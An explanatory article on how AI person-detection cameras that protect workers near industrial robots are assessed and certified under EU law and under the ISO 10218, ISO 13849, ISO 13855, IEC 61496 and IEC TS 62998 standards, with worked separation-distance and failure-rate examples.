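# Certifying AI safety cameras for people working near factory robots

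## What does a safety camera do in a robot cell, and what does certifying it mean?

A safety camera monitors the space around an industrial robot and makes the robot slow down or stop when a person comes too close. Factories today use cages and light barriers, and often run robots far below their possible speed, according to *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. A camera could make the cage unnecessary. But some newer cameras use machine learning to detect people, and the rules for safety equipment were developed around simpler sensors. Manufacturers and testing organizations are still working out how to show that such a camera is good enough to be a worker's only protection.

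In an example cell, a robot arm stands next to a turntable on a factory floor, without a fence. Every two minutes, say, a worker walks up, puts a new part on the turntable and walks away. A camera hangs above the robot. This cell resembles one in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers. The guidance draws on an experiment in which twenty people worked at a real turntable beside a virtual robot.

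### From the image to the brake

The engineer who sets up the cell divides the floor into zones. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a demonstrator for this kind of camera, has three zones. The robot runs at full speed while people stay in the outermost zone, slows when someone enters the middle one, and stops when someone enters the innermost.

Each time the worker walks up, the camera takes an image, and software works out whether it contains a person, and where. A safety controller, which is a computer built to detect its own faults, compares that position with the zones and sends the robot a command to slow or stop. The robot's drives and brakes then bring the arm to rest. In FreeMove, a system from Veo Robotics, up to eight 3D sensors feed a computer with two motherboards, and a separate safety processor checks the boards. Detecting the person and stopping the robot takes time, and the worker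 keeps walking, so the zones have to begin far enough out for the robot to stop before contact. Engineers call the smallest sufficient distance the protective separation distance.

The chain can catch many of its own faults. If a cable breaks, the controller loses its signal and stops the robot. A missed detection is more dangerous because every component is still working. The detector fails to report a person in the monitored space, so the controller receives the same message it would get from an empty cell, and the robot continues at full speed towards the worker.

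A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the detector reports a person where there is none. The robot slows or stops, and the factory loses a few seconds of output. A single false alarm is harmless, but DGUV warns that frequent unwanted stops, even ones where a leg really did cross the boundary, give workers an incentive to tamper with the protection. A maker therefore can't simply tune the detector to report a person on the slightest evidence, even though that would reduce missed detections.

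### Cameras that protect and cameras that only help

The same camera could also count people, record near misses or sound a buzzer, but these are not safety functions. A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), similarly defines it as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk that measure is meant to reduce.

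A quick way to tell whether a camera performs a safety function is to imagine it failing silently while the robot keeps running. In the example cell, the worker would be standing beside a moving arm with nothing to stop it, so the camera performs a safety function. If a light barrier between the worker and the robot stopped the arm whenever someone crossed it, the camera would be an assistance system, because the barrier would still stop the arm if the camera failed.

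Beckers (2025) makes the same distinction in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article on AI in machine safeguarding. Assistance functions formally contribute nothing to the risk reduction that a machine needs, so a factory may use them only in addition to its existing safety functions. For that reason, Beckers recommends them as a way for factories to get some benefit from AI now, while a rigorous safety proof for it remains difficult. DGUV Test, the accident insurers' testing and certification arm, had been blunter in its *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), stating that an AI assistance system "cannot be rated as a safety function" and must not suggest to operators a level of safety that it does not provide. The second point matters because a worker who has learned to trust the buzzer may stop looking at the robot.

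Several AI cameras belong in this group. SICK's *Visionary AI-Assist* describes a system that combines a 3D camera with AI person detection and triggers warnings, for example for drivers of mobile machines. Even the Fraunhofer demonstrator is an assistance system that works alongside conventional measures such as light barriers, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net*. The demanding reliability rules for safety functions apply to a camera only when the cell depends on it for safety.

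### What a trained detector is

A trained detector is a machine-learning model that finds people in camera images. Its developers start with a large collection of images in which someone has drawn a box around every person. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model's own boxes mostly match the drawn ones. After that the developers fix the parameters, and the detector no longer changes while it works. (Some machine-learning systems do go on learning in use. They raise further problems.)

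Nobody writes down what a person looks like for the detector. Kurzidem and colleagues observe that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write such a specification, and that the training data have to take its place. The developers have to test the detector to find out how it will respond to a person who looks unlike anyone in those data.

The older kind of sensor doesn't need to recognise people. A laser scanner or a time-of-flight camera measures the distance to whatever surface is in front of it, and the robot stops if any sufficiently large object is inside the zone, whether it is a crouching worker or a cardboard box. DGUV extends the zone upwards in a cone to the sensor, because a large object held up under the sensor would hide whatever is beneath it. Distance sensors can still miss some objects, such as those that are too small or reflect light poorly.

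These sensors cause needless stops. Flat laser scanners are the worst in this respect because they scan only a single plane. According to The Robot Report, an object a few metres away might be a pair of legs, and the person's arms could be much closer, so the robot has to stop completely. Sensors that measure in three dimensions locate the intrusion better, but they still can't tell a person from a cart.

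A trained detector can tell people from other moving objects. In the cell that Kurzidem and colleagues designed, driverless vehicles pass close to the robot arm all day, and the arm is supposed to ignore them and stop only for people. Detectors can also work with widely available optical cameras. *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance by Wang, Wang and colleagues from the University of York, uses neural networks to judge the separation between robot and operator from such cameras' images. But a detector that is allowed to ignore some objects may also ignore a person. When the Fraunhofer researchers tried a detector on 2,520 images, it missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people they had marked. They had deliberately included hard cases, so it would not necessarily miss a quarter of people on an ordinary shift. The kinds of failure are more informative than the rate. One difficult image shows a person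 bending down to tie a shoe, and another shows a person hidden behind the box they are carrying. The second situation is common in a cell where people carry parts to a turntable.

Patrick Sobalvarro of Veo Robotics, who was selling a system that didn't use machine learning, argued against relying on it in Modern Machine Shop's *Can Vision and Artificial Intelligence Make Every Robot Collaborative*. He said that even very good machine learning might fail once in 10,000 times, which is too often where people can get hurt. If that rate applied to whole approaches, he would be right. A worker who walks up to the robot every two minutes makes 240 approaches in an eight-hour shift, so the camera would miss one about every 42 shifts. If the rate applied to single images, the risk could be much lower, because the next image may well show a worker the camera missed in the last one. But the risk might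 be no lower if a box hid the worker in every image.

### Five things that people call certification

"Certified" on a camera's data sheet might refer to any of several things, and they differ a great deal in what they prove.

A standard is a document that sets out technical requirements and tests, written by a committee at a body such as ISO or IEC. It is not binding on its own. However, the EU cites some European standards in its Official Journal, which makes them harmonised standards. Authorities presume that a product that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

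Makers must meet those legal requirements, which from 20 January 2027 come from the Machinery Regulation, the replacement for a 2006 directive. The requirements are broad. For instance, a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a protective device must either stay fully effective or give a stop command. They include no failure rate or test procedure for a camera, so makers rely heavily on standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that harmonised standards on AI do not yet exist under the regulation, which a July 2026 reform made the main framework, rather than the EU's AI Act, for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

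A maker can also pay a test house to check the camera against a particular document and issue a voluntary certificate. The uses that the certificate supports depend on the document. The German camera maker LUIS advertises an AI camera with a genuine certificate under GS-BAU-70, a test principle for assistance systems. Veo Robotics advertised certification to ISO 13849 at performance level d, a reliability grade for safety functions. Of the two, only Veo's certificate supports using the product as the sole means of stopping a robot.

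A notified body's certificate has legal force. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU countries have designated to assess products before sale, and the law requires their involvement for some kinds of product. In type-examination, the most familiar procedure, the body examines the design and a specimen and then certifies the type. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether every camera with a trained detector needs this. The same company may well run a test house and act as a notified body, so a buyer can't tell from the company's name alone which sort of certificate they have.

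In the last step, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance, and puts the CE marking on the product. It does this whether or not the procedure involved a notified body, so a CE marking alone is not evidence that an outsider has examined the camera. If a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the marking.

### Who answers for the cell

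The camera maker is responsible for the camera. If it sells the camera separately as a safety component, it must assess the camera, document it, declare its conformity and supply instructions for use.

The integrator is the company that combines the robot, gripper, turntable, camera and controller into a working cell, and it is responsible for the whole cell. A robot arm alone does not count as a finished machine. ISO (2025) covers the robot, as "partly completed machinery", in one part of its robot standard and the robot's integration into a cell in another. Under the European Union's regulation, whoever builds the finished cell and sells it under their own name is its manufacturer. That company must assess the risks of the complete cell, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, and sign its own declaration.

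The employer must run the cell as its makers intended and protect the people who work there, under rules that each EU country sets. The integrator must give the employer a handbook that explains the entire cell, its intended use and its limits, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. An employer also takes on the manufacturer's duties, perhaps without meaning to, if it builds a cell for its own use or substantially modifies one. Replacing an old cell's fence with a camera probably counts as a substantial modification.

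Buying a certified camera doesn't fulfil the integrator's responsibilities, because the camera's certificate ends at the camera's output. It can't cover how long a particular robot takes to stop with a particular part in its gripper, or where the integrator drew the zones. To test the effect of zone height, DGUV's researchers asked 43 school pupils, aged 14 and over, to crawl under an invisible detection zone. With the lower edge 300 mm above the floor, 41 of them got through undetected. At 200 mm only one did. A sensor could meet its specification in both cases. The test protocol in COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* therefore covers the sensor, data processing and control decisions together, using a high-speed camera to check whether the robot keeps its distance in situations chosen for their danger.

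### The layers of standards

The standards follow the order in which an integrator works, from the hazards of the whole machine down to the single sensor.

- Risk assessment: ISO 12100 is the entry point, a method for finding a machine's hazards and deciding which of them need reducing.
- Robots: ISO 10218-1 covers the robot and ISO 10218-2 the finished cell, including, since the 2025 edition, what IBF Solutions lists as requirements for stations where people load parts by hand.
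- Control systems: ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 grade how reliably the chain from sensor to brake carries out a safety function.
- Protective sensors: IEC 61496 applies to equipment such as light curtains, laser scanners and some camera systems, and IEC TS 62998 to safety-related sensors more generally.
- AI guidance: ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI and functional safety, and a fuller document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when Kurzidem and colleagues wrote and borrowed their method from the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 instead.

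## How early must the camera detect a person, and how reliable must it be?

ISO 10218, the robot standard, has rules for how early the camera must detect a person and how reliable it must be. It classes the example cell as speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from any person. A formula gives that distance, and the required reliability comes from either a table of default grades or a risk assessment.

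### What the 2025 edition took over

The 2011 edition did not deal with people and robots sharing a space. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added requirements for this in 2016 (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). Most of those requirements are now in Part 2 of the 2025 edition, which covers finished cells. Part 2 includes a clause on speed and separation monitoring and an annex on calculating the distance. The annex is normative, so an integrator who claims to follow the standard must also follow the annex.

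The standard describes two other safety functions for shared spaces. In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm directly. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person but must stay below set limits of force and pressure. The committee also dropped the term "collaborative robot". KANBrief's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), an account of the final drafts in a German occupational safety magazine, explains that such terms describe the application and not the robot. For example, an arm that is otherwise safe to touch can injure someone when it holds a knife.

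The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) made both parts harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, but only under the old Machinery Directive. The decision repeals the whole list of these standards from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation takes over, so both parts will need a new citation to keep their status. According to KANBrief, the drafts also left out some of the new law's requirements, including those on self-developing AI in safety functions.

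### The separation distance, term by term

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the worker walks straight towards the robot while the arm moves straight towards the worker. Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of distances. In slightly simplified notation it is:

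S = K × (T₁ + T₂) + V × T₁ + D + C + Z

- K × (T₁ + T₂) is the distance the person covers. K is the walking speed, T₁ is the reaction time between the person crossing the boundary and the robot starting to brake, and T₂ is the time the braking takes. The person keeps walking through both.
- V × T₁ is the distance the robot covers at its full speed V before it starts to brake.
- D is the robot's stopping distance, which it covers while braking.
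- C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a part of the body can get past the boundary before the sensor responds. A worker may be leaning forward with an arm stretched out.
- Z is the position uncertainty. It includes the error in the camera's estimate of where the person is and the error in the controller's estimate of where the arm is.

Suppose the arm in the example cell moves at 1.0 m/s, the chain from camera to brake needs 0.2 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop.

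| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person, during reaction and stopping | 1.6 m/s × (0.2 s + 0.4 s) | 0.96 m |
| Robot, during reaction | 1.0 m/s × 0.2 s | 0.20 m |
| Robot, while stopping | | 0.20 m |
| Intrusion allowance | | 0.85 m |
| Position uncertainty, person and robot | | 0.10 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 2.31 m |

The camera therefore has to detect the worker at least 2.31 m from the arm.

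If the camera's software needs another 0.1 s, the separation distance grows by 0.26 m, because the worker walks another 0.16 m and the arm moves another 0.10 m. A maker who wants fewer false alarms might have the software wait for three more images before it reports a person, which takes 0.1 s at 30 images a second. The factory would then lose about a quarter of a metre of floor all round the robot. Weaker braking can increase the distance more. If a heavy part in the gripper halved the deceleration, the arm would need 0.8 s and 0.4 m to stop, and the separation distance would rise to 3.15 m.

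Some trained detectors are slow enough to add substantially to the required separation. In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif timed three detectors on the same graphics card, each locating a worker in images from several cameras. The fastest processed 22.7 sets of images a second and the slowest 6.2, or about 0.16 s per set. If the slowest detector handles one set at a time, a worker who crosses the boundary just after the cameras have taken a set could go undetected for up to about 0.32 s, while the detector finishes that set and processes the next. This delay alone adds 0.84 m to the separation. A delay before restarting adds no distance, so Bermuth and colleagues' system releases the robot only once the space has been free for 0.1 s.

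A missed detection has the same effect as a slow reaction. If the detector misses the worker in the first ten images after the worker crosses the boundary, the robot starts braking a third of a second late. The worker and the arm then end up 0.87 m closer than the formula allows for, which is more than the intrusion allowance.

Leaving terms out of the calculation gives a shorter distance. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues calculated about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. They left out the intrusion allowance, which they considered relevant only to sensors mounted in a different orientation, and the position uncertainties, which they considered negligible. With the allowances from the example cell, their result would have been 1.75 m. They also used an average reaction time of 28 ms, whereas the current edition of the standard on positioning safeguards (ISO, 2024) defines a device's response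 time as a maximum. In their later tests, the average was 36 ms with one person in view and 54 ms with two, measured only from the moment the vision system sent its result. A few hundredths of a second hardly matter at these speeds, but the increase with the number of people in view does, because the integrator needs a figure for the busiest moment of the shift.

### From fixed zones to a moving speed limit

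The formula can also be solved for the highest speed the robot may have at a given distance. The arm in the example, which brakes at 2.5 m/s², may move at up to 1.0 m/s when the worker is 2.31 m away and up to 0.56 m/s at 1.8 m. At 1.27 m it must be stationary. A controller that repeats this calculation many times a second can slow the arm gradually, whereas a cell with fixed zones has only two or three speeds.

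Even then the robot may get little done, since the calculation assumes that the worker is walking towards it at full speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) simulated a pick-and-place robot beside a moving person for 15,000 seconds. The robot completed 41 laps under the conventional speed limit. It completed 994 with a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between them and could steer the arm off its path, although the arm strayed badly from its intended position. The gain is not entirely due to the prediction, because the conventional controller had to keep the arm on its path. Such predictions also require the camera to measure how a person's movement is changing, as well as where the person is.

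### Where the walking speed comes from

The 1.6 m/s in the example comes from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards. The 2010 and 2024 editions both give this value, along with 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm.

For a light curtain in front of a fixed machine, the 2010 edition multiplies the approach speed by the total stopping time and adds an intrusion allowance. It has no term for the machine's own movement, because a press doesn't move toward the worker. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a 2026 feasibility study, points out that a walking robot may approach the curtain from the other side, so the two speeds add together. The robot terms in the separation formula account for an arm's movement in the same way.

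The 2024 edition changes the allowances more than the speeds. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where T is the response time of the whole system and Z covers supplementary distances. DDS, the "reaching distance", replaces the old allowance C. Engineers now calculate it from how far a person could reach over, through and under the protective field, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. ISO also added a calculation for moving hazards and a definition of "speed and separation control", a term close to the one in the robot standard. The edition's list of safeguards includes cameras that use stereo vision or a reference pattern. Trained detectors aren't on the list, though it is open-ended.

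The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies to people aged 14 and over. In the example cell, a worker running at 3 m/s would travel 0.84 m farther than the formula assumes before the arm stopped, which would use up nearly all of the intrusion allowance.

The 2025 robot standard cites ISO 13855:2010 and specifies that only that edition applies, but the European Commission has put the 2024 edition on its list. Where the robot standard and ISO 13855 conflict, the robot standard takes precedence for robot cells. The walking speed is the same in both editions, but the reaching allowance can differ, so an assessor can check a calculation only if it states which edition it follows.

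### Smaller zones from recorded positions

Integrators usually size the stopping zone for the worst case, regardless of where people actually walk. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) proposes sizing it from recordings of people's positions instead. The researchers, from the German institute Fraunhofer IPA, mounted a depth camera in two working factory cells. Over several shifts, a trained model located people and sorted them into those working at the cell and those walking past.

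The recordings help in choosing the size of the zone. Under the formula, a smaller zone means that passers-by stop the robot less often, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. The software replays the recorded walks against each candidate zone, counts the stops the zone would have caused, and recommends the zone that loses the least production time to stops and slow running combined. In one cell it proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

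Every candidate zone must still satisfy the separation formula, with the person's speed set at the full 1.6 m/s, and a laser scanner still stops the robot. If the integrator of the example cell shortened the 2.31 m zone by 0.31 m without changing the brakes, the formula would limit the arm to 0.74 m/s, so any gain in output would have to come from fewer interruptions.

The researchers call their figures indicative. The figures come from only two cells, and non-disclosure agreements kept the researchers from publishing all the data. They found no other companies willing to try the system, partly because a factory that changes an accepted zone has to repeat its risk assessment. They now suggest using the method before a cell goes into operation. If the zones changed while the robot was running, the camera would need its own safety rating.

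Bajrami and colleagues argue that an error by their camera can't make the cell less safe, because a safety engineer reviews each proposal and the scanner, not the camera, protects people. This is convincing for the size of the zone. But they also suggest using the recordings in the risk assessment, where an error could do harm, because how often people are exposed to the robot helps determine how reliable its safety functions must be.

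### From a risk to a performance level

ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree, the risk graph, for finding the required performance level (PL). For each hazard, the designer judges whether the injury would normally heal or be severe and permanent, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether avoiding the hazard is possible or scarcely possible. The required level is PL a if the injury would heal, exposure is rare and the hazard is avoidable, and PL e if all three answers are the opposite.

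Bermuth and colleagues applied the graph to a cell in which a robot hands parcels to a worker. For a robot that sets a parcel down on the worker's hand, they chose a mild injury, frequent exposure and a good chance of pulling the hand away, which gives PL b. For a robot that leaves its workspace because of a fault, they chose a severe injury, rare exposure and little chance of escape, which gives PL d. A single safety system that covers both hazards must meet the higher level. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues arrived at PL c for their small arm.

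In the example cell, a worker approaches every two minutes, so exposure is frequent. If the arm could cause permanent injury, the graph gives PL d when the worker can usually get out of the way and PL e when that is scarcely possible. If recordings wrongly showed that people were rarely near the robot, either result would be one level too low.

Each level corresponds to a band of PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. IEC 62061, the other main standard for machine control systems, uses safety integrity levels, which also correspond to PFHD bands.

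| Performance level | PFHD | Average time to a dangerous failure in continuous use | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | SIL 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years | SIL 3 |

A safety system running day and night at the weak end of PL d would fail dangerously once every 114 years on average. Among a thousand such systems, that is about nine dangerous failures each year. Not every failure would injure someone, because a person would also have to walk up to the robot before anyone noticed the fault.

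The 2011 robot standard required PL d with a redundant structure for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition lists the functions with a default level for each. The default is PL d or SIL 2 both for a protective stop, which the camera in the example cell triggers, and for the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. The emergency stop, which is a backup for the other safeguards and never a substitute for them, needs only PL c or SIL 1. IBF Solutions calls this list informative, but ISO's table of contents marks the annex containing it as normative.

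An integrator who doesn't want the default can carry out a detailed risk assessment. KANBrief reports that the integrator can choose the method, but the risk parameters and thresholds are fixed so that similar cells should get similar results. The assessment could justify a lower level for a weak, slow robot. It seems unlikely to give less than PL d for a heavy arm that a worker approaches 240 times a shift, so PL d is the sensible target for the camera.

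The performance level (PL) applies to the whole safety function, from the camera through the controller to the brakes, and the PFHD values of the parts add up. If the controller contributes 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the robot's stopping function 4 × 10⁻⁷, the camera's value must be below 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ to keep the total in the PL d band. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a design built around components suitable for PL e, but doesn't claim PL e for the complete system, because nobody has validated a PFHD for the humanoid's stopping function.

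### What PL d requires besides a low failure rate

PFHD is a calculated figure, and ISO 13849-1 attaches conditions to the design behind it. Bermuth and colleagues summarise the main ones.

- The category describes the structure. Category B is a basic single channel, and category 1 is a single channel with well-tried components. Category 2 adds regular self-tests. Categories 3 and 4 have redundancy, so that one fault doesn't disable the safety function, and category 4 must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults.
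- The mean time to dangerous failure rates the hardware of each channel. From 3 years it counts as low, from 10 as medium and from 30 as high.
- Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. Below 60% it counts as none, from 60% as low, from 90% as medium and from 99% as high.
- A common-cause failure disables both channels at once, as when a cabinet overheats. The standard has a checklist of countermeasures, such as separate cabling and different technologies, and a redundant design needs at least 65 of 100 points.
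- Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or software. They have no place in the PFHD calculation. The maker has to prevent them through careful specification, development, review and testing.

SIL 2 involves similar work, described in different terms. IEC 62061 requires an assessment of how many hardware faults the system can tolerate and what fraction of its failures are either safe or detected. It also has separate requirements for systematic failures, so switching from one scale to the other doesn't exempt a camera from them.

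The requirement for redundancy has loosened. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, notes that category 3 is no longer mandatory if the PFHD is low enough, and raises the possibility of single-channel safety systems for robots. A single channel would depend heavily on its self-tests. A self-test can find a dead pixel or a corrupted memory cell, but a test that finds when the detector has missed a person is much harder to design.

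Two channels don't necessarily help with that either. Suppose a maker builds a camera unit from two identical channels, each with its own lens and computer and a copy of the same trained detector. Each channel has a mean time to dangerous failure of 50 years, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so one channel alone would fall in the PL c band. The channels monitor each other and detect 90% of dangerous faults, and the maker assumes 2% of faults affect both channels at once.

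The shared faults then contribute 2% of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The unit also fails if one channel fails undetected and the other fails later. For a service life of 20 years, the two-channel formula in IEC 62061 gives about 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for such failures. The total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is comfortably within PL d and close to PL e.

The 2% figure depends on how well the maker has separated the channels. If both channels sit behind one dusty window and share a power supply, so that half of all faults affect both, the total rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the unit drops to PL c.

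Suppose the worker walks up to the turntable carrying a large box in front of them. The hardware is working correctly, but both copies of the detector miss the worker for the same reason. The comparison between the channels therefore finds no disagreement, and the robot continues at full speed. This is a systematic failure, because it can happen again the next time someone carries such a box. The calculated PFHD is still 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, because it covers only random hardware faults. To claim PL d, the maker would also have to show that the detector doesn't miss people in the situations that will arise in the cell.

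## What do the standards for protective sensors test, and which cameras have passed?

PFHD covers only hardware faults, so a maker needs other standards to show that a working camera detects the worker. IEC 61496 contains tests for familiar kinds of sensor, and IEC TS 62998-1 gives a general method for sensors that IEC 61496 doesn't fit. Neither contains a ready-made test for a trained detector.

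### The IEC 61496 series

IEC 61496 covers equipment that detects people without touching them and brings the machine to a safe state before they can get hurt. Part 1 sets requirements and tests for all such devices, and other parts add more for light curtains (part 2), laser scanners (part 3) and cameras (part 4). The series also grades devices by how they handle their own faults. A type 2 device tests itself at intervals, so a fault can go unnoticed until the next test. A type 3 device must keep people protected after any single fault, and a type 4 device must also do so when faults accumulate.

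Two technical specifications cover cameras. In part 4-2, the camera views a known pattern and reports an object when something blocks part of the pattern. It needs no information about the object's thickness, shape, surface or location (IEC, 2022). Part 4-3 covers stereo vision, in which two or more cameras a fixed distance apart photograph the same scene. Software finds the same point in each image and calculates its distance from the difference in its position between the images, which is larger for nearer points.

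Part 4-3 of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022) applies only within limits that an integrator could easily overstep. The detection zone must start at least four times as far from the camera as the distance between its lenses, which is 1.2 m for lenses 30 cm apart. If the camera hangs 3 m above the floor, the head of a 1.9 m tall worker is only 1.1 m below it, too close for reliable detection. An object must also appear at least 5 pixels wide in the image. If 1,200 pixels span 6 m of floor, each pixel covers 5 mm, so an object at floor level must be at least 25 mm across, which includes an arm but excludes a finger.

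A camera may need extra tests if it uses colour, points horizontally or has a changing background. In the example cell, the background changes constantly because the turntable rotates and the robot arm moves through the picture.

### What happens to a test piece

In this series, a sensor's detection capability is its ability to detect specified test pieces in its detection zone. The maker states it as a size. Part 4-3 covers values up to 200 mm, and protecting fingers requires a value of about 14 mm.

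The specification also calls for black, grey and white test pieces and includes low-contrast conditions, because a stereo camera can't match points on a surface that looks the same everywhere. IEC explains the optics using a plain sphere in front of a background that is the same colour, half as bright or twice as bright. Under a single lamp, even a sphere the same colour as the background is slightly visible, because one side is brighter than the other. Another test piece is made of retro-reflective material, like the strips on high-visibility clothing, which sends light straight back to its source and can dazzle a camera.

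Floor gratings can also cause errors because the software may match one bar with the next and calculate the wrong distance, so part 4-3 gives examples of repeating backgrounds for testers to use. In the lighting tests, testers shine a lamp on the background and directly into the camera. If the camera projects its own pattern onto the scene to create contrast, they run a second device of the same design beside it, because the software could confuse the two patterns.

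Position measurements vary, so a test piece on the edge of the detection zone will sometimes appear to be just outside it. The camera therefore has to respond somewhat beyond the edge. IEC calls this outer band the tolerance zone, and the camera detects the piece less reliably there than it must inside the detection zone. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 mm. The camera then has to respond 74 mm beyond the edge to miss a piece at the edge no more than once in 10,000 measurements, or 95 mm beyond it to miss no more than once in a million. The integrator adds the tolerance zone to the minimum distance, so the lower miss rate requires 21 mm more space.

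A moving test piece must also stay in the zone long enough for the camera to respond. If the camera takes ten images a second, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s moves 16 cm between images. Software that needs three images to report an object needs a zone about half a metre deep, or the worker could pass through it and reach the robot before the camera reacts.

Part 4-3 lists single faults in the electronics. The test house introduces them one at a time and checks that the sensor responds safely.

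The working group that drafted part 4-3 was still uneasy about the technology. It wrote that many issues depend heavily on expertise in particular test methods, and that these devices would be unsuitable for safety if nobody could establish a high level of confidence in them. The 2015 edition therefore required an independent review, though the 2022 edition only recommends one. All this concerns cameras that work by geometry, which are much easier to analyse than trained detectors.

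### Why a test piece tells little about a trained detector

A few test pieces can represent every worker only because the sensor works by simple physics. If a stereo camera detects a 200 mm piece in black, grey, white and reflective material, in bad light and against a difficult background, it should also detect larger objects whose surfaces fall between those extremes. A person is larger than the test piece in any clothing or posture. The tester doesn't need to try a worker carrying a box, because the box would also make the camera stop the robot.

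A detector trained to find people should ignore a plain black cylinder, so a good one would fail the test. If the maker also trained it to report cylinders, it would pass, but the test wouldn't show how it responds to people. A mannequin would be a more sensible test piece, although the result would mainly show that the detector can find that mannequin in that pose.

A tester also can't assume that a larger or better-lit person is easier to detect. A detector might find a worker 6 m away but miss one directly under the camera who fills half the image, if its training images included few such views. The camera in the example cell looks down on heads and shoulders, an angle that most photographs of people don't show.

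Widening the zone doesn't help much either. The extra 21 mm works for position errors because they are small and vary from one measurement to the next. But when a person was hidden behind the box they were carrying, the Fraunhofer researchers' detector reported nobody at all, and a wider zone would not have changed that. The fault catalogue doesn't help here, since no component failed.

IEC recognises this limit. Part 4-3 doesn't address "complex classification or differentiation of the object detected", and part 4-2 has the same exclusion. But a maker can use part 4-3 to test the lenses, lighting and electronics of a stereo camera that contains a trained detector. Part 4-3 refers the maker to IEC TS 62998-1 for whatever it doesn't cover.

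### The general route: IEC TS 62998-1

The edition in force is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019). It applies to protective sensors for which a product standard such as IEC 61496 is missing or incomplete, and its scope explicitly includes telling people apart from other objects. IEC is now turning it into a full standard. National committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote on the draft, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026) (Slovenian for "safety of machinery"). The IEC draft's catalogue entry gives September 2027 as the publication date. The European committee CENELEC ran a parallel vote, which should make it a European standard as well.

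According to the draft's introduction, the older standards aren't enough. IEC 61496 covers only certain technologies, typical indoor factory conditions, and the detection of adult body parts by their geometry and reflectivity. Functional safety standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 are general enough for any sensor, but in IEC's view they give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect the specified object in its surroundings, which "can result in an intolerable risk to persons".

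The method starts from the required performance level or SIL, which corresponds to a performance class for the sensor. The maker then specifies the objects to detect, their physical properties and the conditions in which the sensor will work. For the example cell, these might include workers in dark overalls, welding flashes from the next cell and dust on the lens. The maker must show by analysis and tests that the sensor still detects people under those conditions. Simulation can support this. The draft specifies different measures for sensors of low and high complexity, and it limits the performance class a maker can claim for two sensors working together.

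The standard distinguishes measurements from decisions. "The nearest surface is 2.40 m away, give or take 0.05 m" is a measurement, and its coverage probability is the chance that the true distance lies within the stated range. "There is a person in the zone" is a decision, and its decision probability is the chance that it is right. The draft sets minimum values for both probabilities where people rely on the safety function frequently. A trained detector mostly makes decisions, so a minimum decision probability suits it better than a requirement to find a cylinder of a given size.

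Another table in the draft limits how often environmental interference may cause a sensor to lose its detection capability. An annex explains these limits using assumed demand rates, which are how often someone needs the protection. The demand rate strongly affects what share of approaches a camera may miss. The worker in the example cell approaches the robot 30 times an hour. If missed approaches alone had to stay below 10⁻⁶ an hour, the upper limit of the PL d band, the camera could miss only about one approach in 30 million.

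A sensor may also output confidence information, so a controller could slow the robot whenever the camera's confidence is low. With a distance sensor, a weak or noisy signal indicates that the reading may be unreliable. A trained detector's confidence is useful only if it drops when the detector is about to make a mistake, and the maker would have to demonstrate this.

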